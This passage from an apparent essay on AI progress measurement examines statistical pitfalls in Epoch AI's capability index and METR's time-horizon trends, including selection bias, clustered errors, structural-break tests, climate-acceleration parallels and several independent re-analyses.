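The newest record also depends on a small difference. The news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had beaten OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160. One Epoch AI table puts Fable 5 behind, 161.00 to 161.29, and the September table puts it ahead again, 162.48 to 161.71. Epoch AI says that it applies no significance threshold, so any model with a higher estimate becomes the new leader, and that some models have lost the lead by differences well within the confidence intervals.

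A score that is too high by chance can also keep later models from setting records. The upper end of GPT-4's interval in the September table is 130.06. If GPT-4 had scored that high, none of the next four record-setters would have beaten it, and the second point in the series would date from September 2024 instead of February.

Release dates can also be wrong. Epoch AI's earlier analysis lists Gemini 1.5 Pro as a record-setter with 132.32 points and a date of 24 May 2024. The September table separates two versions of that model. The May version scores 127.17, well short of a record, and the version with 132.69 came out on 24 September, after o1-mini had scored higher. The earlier table therefore seems to date the later version's score four months too early. The date matters because the series has only 17 points and this one falls six weeks after the date where Epoch AI placed its bend.

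A constant bias does not affect the growth rate, because it raises the whole line equally. Bias affects the slope only if the size of the errors or the number of serious competitors changes over time. If each record were the best of two equal candidates in 2023 and the best of five in 2026, with errors of 2 points, the bias would grow by 1.2 points. That would add about 0.4 points a year to the slope, which is small next to 13.6 points a year. METR's growing errors inflate the measured growth of time horizons, while the ECI's shrinking errors reduce the measured growth of the index.

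### Who chooses when to release and what to test

Laboratories decide when to release models, and they can hold one back until it beats its rivals. Statisticians call this informative sampling, because the date of an observation depends on its value. The effect is similar to winner's bias, because a laboratory may never release a model that falls short, or may release it only after more work.

Informative sampling also hides slow periods at the end of a series, because a frontier series always ends at a record. When Epoch AI collected its data on 1 September 2026, the last record was 84 days old. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had come out in July and scored 161.1 and 161.6 points, both below Claude Fable 5's score. By 27 August, Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models had reached 165.0, 2.5 points above the actual frontier, but no data point in the fit reflects that shortfall. The September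 records then ended the pause. A series that records the current best score every day would have shown the pause as it happened.

Some critics argue that METR's choice of models produces its trend. In their view, METR adds a model mainly when it expects the model to advance the frontier, so each new point is almost certain to continue the trend. One reply is that the trend also depends on release dates, which METR doesn't choose. Solving one more task implies faster progress if the model comes out two months after the last one than if it comes out a year later. METR's defenders also point out that the exponential trend appears with several ways of converting pass rates into time horizons, extends over six years, and has parallels in other datasets.

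The published data only partly support the critics. Of the 33 models in Epoch AI's copy of METR's older estimates, only 15 had the longest horizon of any model when they came out. The others include DeepSeek-R1, whose horizon was 27 minutes when o1 had already reached 39, and Qwen2-72B, whose horizon was 2 minutes when a version of GPT-4 had reached 9. METR's January 2026 re-estimate is closer to what the critics describe, since 11 of its 14 models set records.

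Leaving out models below the frontier doesn't affect a frontier series, which excludes them anyway. Leaving out a model that would have set a record makes the measured frontier too low until METR tests a better model, and the next step then looks too large. METR's selection therefore nearly guarantees that the line goes up, but it doesn't determine how fast.

### Model families as clusters

Developers can make many versions of one base model, with different sizes, prices and amounts of reasoning, and the errors of these versions are closely related. Epoch AI merges the most similar versions. For example, its table lists Claude Opus 4.6 with the same score under at least five reasoning settings. Models that a developer sells separately still have separate rows, even if they share a base model.

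The standard remedy is to treat related observations as a cluster and to assume independence only between clusters. For a fitted line, this means adding up each cluster's products of *x*, the distance in time from the average date, and the residual *e* before squaring:

$$\operatorname{Var}(b) \approx \frac{\sum_{c}\left(\sum_{i \in c} x_i e_i\right)^2}{\left(\sum_i x_i^2\right)^2}$$

If a developer's errors all push the slope the same way, they accumulate within the inner sum and the variance rises.

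The ECI record has 18 models from OpenAI, three from Anthropic and two from Google DeepMind, so clustering by developer gives three clusters. With the usual small-sample corrections, this clustering widens the 95% interval for the slope of the 18-date fit from 11.8–15.5 to 8.7–18.5 points a year.

The wider interval is hardly more trustworthy. OLS forces the inner sums to add up to zero across clusters, and Google DeepMind's sum is close to zero, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's are nearly equal and opposite. The interval therefore depends almost entirely on one number, the approximate size of those two sums. With so few clusters, the formula often gives standard errors that are too small, and one model can change the result a great deal.

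A common alternative, the wild cluster bootstrap, randomly flips the signs of whole clusters of residuals and refits the line each time. In its usual form, three clusters allow only eight sign patterns, which come in mirrored pairs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.25. The minimum is 0.125 with four clusters and 0.0625 with five, so no trend can reach the 0.05 threshold with five or fewer developers.

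Clustering by lineage puts each base model and its variants in one group, which gives more clusters. But developers seldom publish which models share a base, and successive base models from one developer are also related. Neither grouping accounts for the errors that come from shared tests.

Resampling individual models also misses these relationships. In its analysis of data to December 2025, Epoch AI drew models at random with replacement and rebuilt the frontier each time. This correctly accounts for uncertainty about which models set records. Any given model is missing from about 37% of the samples. When GPT-5 Pro (150.33 points) is missing, GPT-5.1 (150.25) or GPT-5 (150.00) usually takes its place. The resampled frontiers are therefore more alike than they would be if the models were independent, and the resulting intervals are probably too narrow.

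## Testing whether a trend has changed pace

A claim that progress has sped up means that a series has a steeper slope after some date, called the breakpoint, than before it. The standard tests differ mainly in how the analyst chose that date.

### A break at a date fixed in advance

The Chow test fits one line to all *n* points and records the sum of squared residuals, *S*₁. It then fits separate lines to the points before and after the date and adds up their squared residuals, *S*₂. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test measures whether the gain is larger than chance would produce:

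$$F=\frac{(S_1-S_2)/2}{S_2/(n-4)}$$

The numerator is the improvement in fit per extra parameter (a second level and a second slope), and the denominator is the scatter that remains. Without a break, *F* is typically about 1. Suppose 20 points give *S*₁ = 1.00 and *S*₂ = 0.64, so that *F* is 4.5. With independent errors and no break, *F* would exceed 3.63 only 5% of the time, so this result is significant at the 5% level (p = 0.028).

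That p-value is valid only if the analyst chose the date without using the series. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, which is an independent reason to test that month. But an analyst who picks this event from a dozen others because the scores rose afterwards has still used the series to choose the date.

### Searching for the date

With 20 points, an analyst who requires at least three on each side can split the series in 15 places. Trying them all and keeping the largest *F* makes a false positive more likely, though less so than 15 independent tests would, because neighbouring splits share most of their data. The critical value of 3.63 is for a single *F*, so it is too low for the largest of 15. More fundamentally, the ordinary theory fails because a series with no break has no true break date for the estimate to approach.

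The sup-F test allows for the search:

1. Exclude a share of the series at each end, usually 15%, where one of the two lines would have too few points.
2. Calculate *F* at every remaining date.
3. Take the largest.
4. Compare it with the distribution of the largest *F* in series that have no break.

In 1993, Andrews published critical values for the last step. Andrews recalculated them in *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (2003), using 100,000 simulations instead of 10,000, after a reader found that the values for eight coefficients were too small. The statistic in Andrews's table is *F* multiplied by the number of coefficients that may change.

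| Search | 5% value, one coefficient | 5% value, two coefficients | Two coefficients, as an *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, date fixed in advance | 3.84 | 5.99 | 3.00 |
| Middle 50% of the series | 7.87 | 10.78 | 5.39 |
| Middle 70% | 8.68 | 11.72 | 5.86 |
| Middle 90% | 9.71 | 12.80 | 6.40 |

The *F* of 4.5 in the example is significant if the analyst fixed the date in advance, but not if they searched for it, because searching raises the threshold to 5.86. At a fixed date, *F* would exceed 5.86 by chance only 0.3% of the time, so searching raises the risk of a false positive about as much as running 18 independent tests.

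These values are only a rough guide for trend lines. They are for long series, and the theory behind them covers explanatory variables that are stationary, that is, fluctuate around a stable level, as Perron and Yamamoto note in their history of these tests. The explanatory variable in a trend line is time, which is not stationary because it always increases. O'Reilly and Whelan (2005), in *Testing Parameter Stability*, also found that the test performs poorly with Andrews's values when the explanatory variables are highly persistent or the variance of the errors changes. Simulating critical values for the series at hand is safer.

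Bai and Perron (1998) developed a method for testing for more than one break. It finds the best-fitting dates for each number of breaks, then tests whether adding another break improves the fit by more than searching for its date would by chance. AI series are rarely long enough for this method. If every segment needs at least four points, a 20-point series has 13 possible positions for one break and 45 possible pairs of positions for two.

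### Counting the date as a parameter

Many analysts compare models with an information criterion instead of a test. The two common criteria start from *n* ln(*S*/*n*), which falls as the fit improves, and add a penalty for each parameter. The penalty is 2 in Akaike's criterion (AIC) and ln *n* in the Bayesian one (BIC). Analysts choose the model with the lowest total.

A hinge model, in which the line bends without jumping, has one more slope than a straight line. If the analyst also searched for the date of the bend, that date is a second parameter. *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) counts two added parameters for each break in a hinge model and three for each break in a model that can also jump. Leaving out the date halves the penalty for a hinge.

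The table shows how much this matters for 20 evenly spaced points with independent errors and no real break. The t-value is the estimated change in slope divided by its standard error. The false-break rates are calculated upper limits for a search over the middle 70% of the series, and are closest to the true rates in the lower rows.

| Rule for accepting a hinge | t-value needed | False breaks, at most |
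|---|---|---|
| AIC, counting the slope only | 1.3 | 63% |
| BIC, counting the slope only | 1.7 | 40% |
| AIC, counting slope and date | 1.9 | 26% |
| Ordinary 5% test, ignoring the search | 2.1 | 20% |
| BIC, counting slope and date | 2.4 | 11% |
| 5% test that allows for the search | 2.9 | 5% |

Even when the BIC counts the break date as a parameter, it accepts false breaks about twice as often as a 5% test. A lower AIC for a model with a break is therefore weak evidence of a real break unless the analyst also reports how often this happens when the true trend is a straight line.

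### Bends, jumps and smooth curves

After a one-off jump, the old pace resumes, whereas after a hinge the faster pace continues, so the two lead to different forecasts. Fitting a hinge to a series that jumped can show an acceleration that did not happen. Suppose that a three-year series has a constant slope but jumps by one doubling after 27 months. A hinge fitted at that date shows the pace rising by 1.3 doublings a year. A new training method that lifts every later model by the same amount would produce such a jump.

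Fitting separate lines before and after the date allows a jump, but it estimates the change in slope less precisely than a hinge does, unless the break is exactly in the middle of the data. Beaulieu and colleagues prefer the hinge for global temperature because a continuous trend is more physically realistic, and they warn that models with jumps tend to exaggerate changes in trend.

A trend may also steepen continuously, with no single date of change. Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, proves that a break test, given enough data, will still reject the straight line for such a trend and report a breakpoint. A significant break test therefore shows that the rate was not constant, but not that it changed in a particular month.

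Vera-Valdés instead tests for curvature by adding a term such as *t* log *t* or *t*² to the line and checking whether its coefficient is positive. This avoids searching for the date of a change, but it requires assuming the shape of the curve. Estimating the shape too made the standard errors several times larger, even with 56 years of monthly data. AI series are far too short to estimate it.

### False breaks from correlated errors

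Correlated errors come in runs above or below the trend line, and a run near the end of a series looks like a change in slope. Searching for the breakpoint makes a false detection more likely, because the search selects the point where a run looks most like a break.

According to the long-series correction for standard errors, a search for a break that should have a 5% false positive rate has a rate of up to 23% when the autocorrelation is 0.3 and up to 47% when it is 0.5.

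Beaulieu and colleagues fitted one of the main global temperature records assuming independent errors, and found changes in the trend in the 1970s, around 2000 and in 2012. The residuals were strongly correlated, so the fit was invalid. When they modelled the correlation, they found no changes after the 1970s.

A real break can also be mistaken for lasting shocks. Perron (1989) showed that if a series has a fixed trend and one real break, standard tests that ignore the break make it look like a random walk. He treated the dates of the 1929 crash and the 1973 oil shock as known. Zivot and Andrews (1992) searched over all possible dates instead, which requires a stricter threshold for the same reason as in the sup-F test.

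A bootstrap does not automatically account for serial correlation. The usual version fits a straight line, draws the residuals at random one at a time, adds them back to the line and repeats the search for a break on each artificial series. This accounts for the search and for the short length of the series, but drawing residuals one at a time destroys their correlation, so the artificial series have fewer long runs than the real one. *TasteVal*, a benchmark of AI research judgement by Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), tests its break by resampling residuals from a straight line, which accounts for the search but not for serial correlation unless the residuals are drawn in blocks.

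Two versions of the bootstrap can handle correlated residuals better. A block bootstrap keeps runs of neighbouring residuals together. Vera-Valdés multiplied all the residuals in each ten-month block by the same random sign, and chose the block length by checking the false-alarm rate on simulated data. The 672 months of data gave about 67 blocks, but a series of 17 AI models would give only four or five blocks of four, too few to represent chance variation. A parametric bootstrap simulates new series from an estimated model of the correlation. It works with short series, but the estimated correlation is usually too low, so the simulation should also be repeated with higher values.

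### How soon could a speed-up in AI be detected?

Ho and colleagues tested their benchmark-combining method on artificial data with a known pace of progress. In their example, they generated capability scores for 600 models spread evenly over 2020 to 2030. Scores rose in a straight line until the start of 2027 and then at a multiple of that pace, such as double. They added independent, normally distributed noise to each model's score, with a standard deviation of about 0.05 units, or roughly a month of progress at the 0.55 units a year they estimate for real frontier models. The models took a random quarter of 30 artificial benchmarks whose difficulty kept rising at the original pace.

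From these benchmark results, the method re-estimated the models' capabilities, fitted a hinge to the frontier models and searched for the date of the break. It reported an acceleration when the slope ratio (the slope after the break divided by the slope before it) passed a threshold. At baseline noise, it detected a doubling of pace within two to three months. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. The size of the acceleration had surprisingly little effect on detection time.

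When Ho and colleagues ran the method on data with no acceleration, it falsely detected acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. They call the method ad hoc and recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation. Epoch AI wrote in a summary that the method can "reliably detect a two-fold speedup within two to three months", but did not give the false-alarm rate.

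A slope estimated from the first few points after a break is very uncertain. A threshold on the ratio does not account for that uncertainty, so it is easy to cross whether or not the pace has changed. This explains both the fast detection and the false alarms. If a speed-up had a 20% chance beforehand and the method detected every speed-up, an alarm would raise that chance to only 40%.

The two-to-three-month estimate is optimistic for real data. It assumes 60 models a year, or 10 to 15 in that time, all on the frontier trend, while the ECI record has gained a new point only about every seven weeks. It also assumes that the noise is independent from one model to the next, but a shared training method or set of tasks could push several real models off the trend together. The assumed noise may be too small as well. Judging from models scored on both scales, its 0.05 units are about 1.2 ECI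 points, while measurement error alone is about 2.8 points for GPT-4 and 0.9 for o1. The published formula adds the noise only before the break, though that may be a misprint.

Finally, the artificial break is sudden, but Epoch AI acknowledges that a real acceleration might be gradual. The artificial scores also follow the same equation that the method uses to estimate them. On the real data, the slope ratio was 1.95, just below the threshold of 2.

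### The search for a surge in global warming

Climate scientists have debated the same question with better data. After the record heat of 2023, many people claimed that warming had sped up. Beaulieu and colleagues tested this claim on four records of global temperature up to 2023, using models that allowed for correlated noise and an unknown break date. They found a break between 1963 and 1973 in all four records, and no later break in any of them.

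They also examined the period since 1970 separately. In one record, the most likely date for a surge was 2012. Warming ran at 0.019°C a year before 2012 and 0.029°C a year after it, an increase of 53%. The t-value of the difference was 1.53. The threshold for significance would have been 2.01 if the date had been fixed in advance. To find the threshold for a date chosen by searching the data, they simulated 100,000 series with the same trend, noise and autocorrelation but no break, and recorded the largest t-value in each. This gave a threshold of 3.11.

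The search mattered more than the correlation in this case because the estimated autocorrelation of the yearly values since 1970 was only 0.09. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026), which discusses the same surge, gives 0.53, so the amount of correlation is open to dispute even in a closely studied record.

Beaulieu and colleagues then calculated how large a surge would have to be to count as significant:

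| Surge begins | Years of data after it | Increase needed now | Increase needed by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 34 | 67% | 55% |
| 2008 | 16 | 75% | 39% |
| 2010 | 14 | 84% | 39% |
| 2012 | 11 | 107% | 40% |
| 2015 | 9 | 133% | not given |

The 2012 row uses data to 2023, and the other rows use data to 2024. Across all four records, the smallest detectable increase was 55%. The negative result therefore could not rule out an increase of 53%, hence the "yet" in the paper's title. The model also put the 2023 temperature above the 99th percentile of what the old trend predicted, but one extreme year is not evidence of a new slope.

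Two years later, Foster and Rahmstorf reported a significant acceleration in data to 2024. According to Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says*, they used the same statistical method but first removed the effects of natural drivers, mainly El Niño, volcanoes and the sun. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considers the analysis generally sound but points out that its tests ignore the uncertainty in removing these effects, and that the raw temperatures still show no detectable acceleration. Vera-Valdés also controlled for El Niño and the sun and found significant curvature in all five records at the end of 2025. When Vera-Valdés re-ran the test each month and corrected for the repetition, only three records showed a detectable acceleration.

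So the apparent contradiction came mostly from the amount of noise left in the data. Removing known sources of noise can reveal a change sooner than waiting for more data, but the result depends on how well the analyst removed them. For AI, the equivalent would be to test every model on the same tasks with the same software and effort.

### The smallest change a short series can reveal

For a hinge with *n*₁ evenly spaced points before the break and *n*₂ after it, the standard error of the change in slope is approximately

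$$SE=\frac{\sqrt{3}\,\sigma}{d}\left(\frac1{n_1}+\frac1{n_2}\right)^{3/2}$$

where σ is the scatter around the line and *d* the time between points. For the 2012 temperature break it gives 0.0065°C a year, the same as Beaulieu and colleagues' figure.

The smaller of the two numbers matters most. The table gives the slope ratio that an estimate must reach to be significant, assuming 15 models before the break, independent errors and the threshold of 2.9 for a break date found by searching the data. The test would detect a true change of that size only about half the time. For the test to detect a change 80% of the time, the increase in slope would have to be nearly a third larger.

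| Models after the break | Scatter half the progress between models | Scatter equal to it | Scatter twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 15 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

The five METR horizons used earlier are close to the case in the first column, with a scatter of 0.35 doublings and about 0.6 doublings of progress between the recent models. In the middle column, five models after the break are enough to detect a change only if the pace has risen by about 70%, for example from a doubling every seven months to one every four. At one record every seven weeks, five models would take about eight months to collect. A longer history hardly helps, because with three models after the break, even an unlimited number before it would lower the required ratio of new to old pace only from 2.3 to 2.0.

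A change in pace is hardest to detect among the newest models, partly because there are few of them. A test that excludes 15% of the series at each end cannot place a break among the last three of 20 models, and including them would raise the critical value. The latest model also has the most influence on the estimated slope after the break, yet it usually has the widest confidence interval in METR's data, and its ECI score is likely to change as more benchmark results arrive.

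## Re-analyses of METR's time horizons

METR calculates its trend in two stages, first estimating each model's time horizon from its passes and failures, then fitting a line through the horizons. Statisticians inside and outside METR have redone both stages under different assumptions, mostly with the same data.

### From passes and failures to a horizon

The suite's 228 tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. Each model attempts each task several times, typically six or eight, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results separately:

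$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta\,(\ln h-\ln t)$$

Here *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes people a time *t*. For each model, the fit estimates the horizon *h*, which is the task length at which *p* is 50%, and the slope β, which sets how fast *p* falls as tasks get longer. The same two numbers give the 80% horizon, *h*/4^(1/β).

In December 2025, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizons at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80% success, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The logistic curve through these two points has a slope of 0.585 and predicts success on 72% of one-hour tasks and 26% of 30-hour tasks, about the length of the suite's longest tasks.

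METR bootstraps over task families, tasks and attempts separately for each model. For Claude Opus 4.5, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons ranged from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a fitting mistake, a penalty proportional to β² that made every curve flatter than the data warranted. Flattening increases the horizon of a strong model, which passes most of the suite, because its curve then crosses 50% at a longer task length. It tends to reduce the horizon of a weak model, which fails most of the suite. The mistake therefore raised recent horizons by up to 20%, had less effect on earlier ones, and made the trend too steep. METR has since made the penalty 10,000 times weaker, which in practice removes it.

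### What the second stage ignores

In the second stage, METR fits the logarithm of the horizon against the release date using OLS, which ignores the errors that models share because they attempt the same tasks. METR's resampling also misses these errors because it draws a fresh set of tasks for each model.

METR had to estimate most of the times it lists for its long tasks. An error in those times affects only the recent models and changes the slope at the end of the trend line. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, one of the 2025 paper's main authors, credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that METR could therefore be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

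Suppose that METR's listed times for tasks over three hours are 50% too long, and that this inflates the horizons used earlier for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by the same factor. Correcting the error would lengthen the doubling time from 151 to 164 days for the five models since GPT-4, and from 120 to 173 days for the four models since February 2025. Progress since February 2025 would then no longer be faster than progress since GPT-4.

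Kwa argues that such errors hardly matter for the long-run trend, because the tasks' lengths span a factor of about 10,000. The LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by propagating the uncertainty in human times through both stages. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic timing error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

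Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR leaves those attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, which would make the listed times for those tasks too short and could change the doubling time.

### METR's own alternatives

Later in March 2026, Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, tried eleven other ways of fitting the curves, along with changes to the task data. Most of them lowered the 50% horizons of recent models. The effect was largest for Claude Opus 4.6, which was the top-scoring model at the time.

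| Version of the calculation | Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected method | 12 h |
| Every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes counts as a pass | 9 h |
| One slope β for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for noise in the tasks' lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, the horizon falls even though the model does better. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail them. A few such failures make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper, which shortens the horizon.

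The version in the third row best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. Estimating a separate slope for each model, as METR does, seems to add more noise than information.

The private-only result depends on very few tasks. The suite's five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, are public, and Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than Claude Opus 4.5 on four of them. On one, the success rate rose from 0% to 100%. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the tasks, and Barry suspects the result simply shows how much a handful of tasks can change a time horizon.

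The noise adjustment addresses a selection effect like the one that inflates record scores. Barry estimated that 80% of single human timings are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. The longest listed times are therefore likely to be overestimates. Barry added more noise to the lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The method is rough, and Barry could not rule out a reduction in the horizon of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

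*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's published interval for the model as 5 to 66 hours, which includes all these values. But the noise did not substantially change the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5, so correcting for it lowers only the most recent part of the trend line. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60-minute horizon, a 12-hour horizon implies a doubling every 97 days, while the adjusted horizon implies one every 118 days.

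### Four curves through the same points

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) replaces METR's two-stage fit with a single joint fit. It uses item response theory, a method for scoring students and exam questions together, to estimate an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each task. Difficulty depends on the logarithm of the time humans take, plus a random term because tasks of the same length are not equally hard. Since all the AI models share the same task difficulties, the joint fit accounts for some of the shared error that METR's second stage leaves out.

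Moss then modeled the growth of ability over time in four ways. If ability rises in a straight line, horizons grow exponentially, with an estimated doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). The other three models have no single doubling time. All four fitted the data about equally well, and their scores for predicting held-out results differed by at most about six points, but their forecasts were very different.

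| Growth of ability | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

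The forecasting group AI Futures suggested 125 years as a possible threshold for a fully automated programmer. Switching from a straight line to a quadratic moves the average date 31 months earlier, which is more than the 28-month width of the straight line's 95% interval. An interval calculated for one trend shape therefore leaves out at least as much uncertainty as it includes.

The forecasts diverge because they extend far beyond the data. At 2,000 working hours a year, 125 years is about 250,000 hours. That is 15 doublings beyond the time horizon of GPT-5.2, the newest model in the analysis, which is roughly six hours. The data since GPT-4 cover fewer than seven doublings. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, and the data had almost no effect on the estimate of that date.

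Kwa replied in the comments that METR has data back to 2019, and that he expected only a straight line and a power law that curves slightly upwards to fit it. Moss added the older models and found that the four shapes still fitted about equally well, though none of the smooth curves captured well a visible kink near the start of the newer data. Moss also acknowledges that the model's intervals are too narrow because it treats human times as known.

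### What an 80% horizon means

Moss also claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. A "typical" 80% horizon is the task length at which a model has an 80% chance of success on a task of average difficulty for that length. A "marginal" 80% horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance on a randomly chosen task of that length. The two are equal at 50%, because unusually hard and unusually easy tasks cancel out. At 80%, hard tasks lower the average success rate by more than easy ones raise it, since success can't exceed 100%, so the marginal horizon is shorter.

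For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of less than a minute, compared with METR's 15 minutes. Moss initially argued that METR reports something close to the typical value, while users need the marginal one.

Kwa answered that METR's method is closer to the marginal value. METR fits its curve to every attempt at every task of a given length, without calculating an average difficulty. For the newest model in Moss's data at the time, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, while Moss's estimates were 110 minutes for the typical version and 5 minutes for the marginal one.

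Barry had built a separate Bayesian model and agreed that the marginal version was the right target, but his 80% horizons were about twice METR's. He thought the tasks that nobody had timed might explain the gap. Moss's model treats errors in the estimated lengths of these tasks as real differences in difficulty, which lowers the marginal horizon. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR calculates the typical value, but doubted that METR's figure matches either definition.

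Three careful analyses of overlapping data therefore give estimates of the 80% horizon that differ by more than a factor of ten. The difference affects the trend less, because it shifts the whole line down without changing its slope. In Moss's forecasts, using the marginal horizon instead of the typical horizon delays the date of a one-month horizon by 20 months if ability grows linearly and by 11 months if it grows quadratically.

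METR's 80% series is also a weak second check on the 50% trend because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. As Kwa points out in a note for METR, a model that improves on very long tasks can therefore get a lower 80% horizon.

### Repeated runs and unequal steps

Repeated attempts at a task add less information than independent attempts would. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if attempts were independent, a model's attempts at a given task would all have the same result in about 60% of cases. In METR's data, they all had the same result in 83% of cases.

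The pattern is clearest near a model's horizon. According to METR, GPT-5 passed every attempt at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, and failed every attempt at another third. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would all have the same result only about 3% of the time. A 50% horizon therefore mostly describes a mix of tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. Adding new tasks narrows the horizon's confidence interval much more than rerunning the same tasks, which does little.

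New tasks need human completion times, and Nguyen and Fithian note that experts set the listed times for 29% of the tasks because timed attempts were missing or unusable. Their reanalysis takes the listed times as given. They found the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes by replacing METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve shared by all the models.

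They tested two versions of this method by fitting on four fifths of the 79 task families and predicting results on the rest. Both versions beat a version of METR's method on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4. Some of their new horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. The methods nearly agree for the strongest models.

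One of Nguyen and Fithian's results supports the exponential trend. Their method also estimates each model's ability directly, without converting it to human time. After rescaling, these estimates match METR's published horizons with an R-squared of 0.996, a closer match than Nguyen and Fithian's own improved horizons give. METR's line may therefore measure steady growth in ability at software tasks well, even where the conversion into minutes is poor.

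Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*, arguing that the claim that AI is "improving exponentially" requires a scale where each step represents the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature, and that no measure of AI capability has one. The objection doesn't affect the narrower claim that the horizon on these tasks doubles every few months.

### How a flat curve shortens the doubling time

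A doubling time also depends on how steeply success falls with task length. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers, who judged the answers of 41 language models on text-based tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. An answer counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

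Success barely depended on length. A task ten times as long lowered the log-odds of success, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), by only 0.27, compared with 1.08 when Mertens and colleagues re-estimated the slope from METR's data. They then added the release date *R* to the model:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha+\delta R+\beta\log_{10}T$$

At a fixed success rate, the feasible task length *T* must rise as δ*R* rises. It doubles every

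$$\frac{0.301\,|\beta|}{\delta}$$

years, where 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. The doubling time is proportional to the slope, so a flatter curve gives a shorter doubling time for the same improvement in the models.

Mertens and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 2.7 months, shorter than any in METR's January table. With a slope of 0.27, this corresponds to an improvement of about 0.36 log-odds a year. The same yearly improvement on a curve as steep as METR's would give a doubling time of nearly 11 months. At a 60% success rate, one doubling of the time horizon raises the success rate on a given task by about 2 percentage points in the workplace data and about 8 on the steeper curve.

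Success rates have improved more slowly than time horizons. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on 90-minute tasks rose from 60% to more than 70%. The failure rate halves only every 2.2 to 2.8 years. Under the strictest standard, which requires work better than an average worker's, the time horizon doubles even faster, every 1.6 months, but the failure rate takes longer to halve, 3.2 to 4.5 years.

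When the curve is nearly flat, a tiny rise in it gives a doubling time close to zero. In 11 of the 22 job families, the slope was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and in five of those the estimate was positive, so longer tasks were slightly easier. A time horizon has no useful meaning in such cases. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

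Workers' rough reports of task length would make the curve look flatter than it is. But the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole gap with METR's data, and the researchers consider that implausible. The more likely reason is that METR's tasks are software and research problems with checkable answers, while the workplace tasks are open-ended and cover many occupations.

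### When models outgrow the tasks

To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually passes. With the slope calculated above for Claude Opus 4.5, a model with a 16-hour horizon would still complete about 41% of 30-hour tasks. Without enough tasks that the model usually fails, the data would provide little evidence of where success becomes unlikely, and the upper end of the interval would depend mainly on the assumed curve.

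METR's May 2026 result for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Ordinary least squares cannot use a lower bound. Entering Mythos Preview at exactly 16 hours would probably make the slope too shallow, and leaving it out would remove a record. A censored regression avoids both errors by using only the fact that the horizon is 16 hours or more, but it adds little information about the pace.

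In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus objects that the ceiling matters only at 50% success, because the same tasks leave plenty of room at 80%. He is right that there is room, since Barry's figures imply an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. But reasonable changes to the curve can double the 80% horizons of recent models, so the 80% series avoids the ceiling while its level is less certain.

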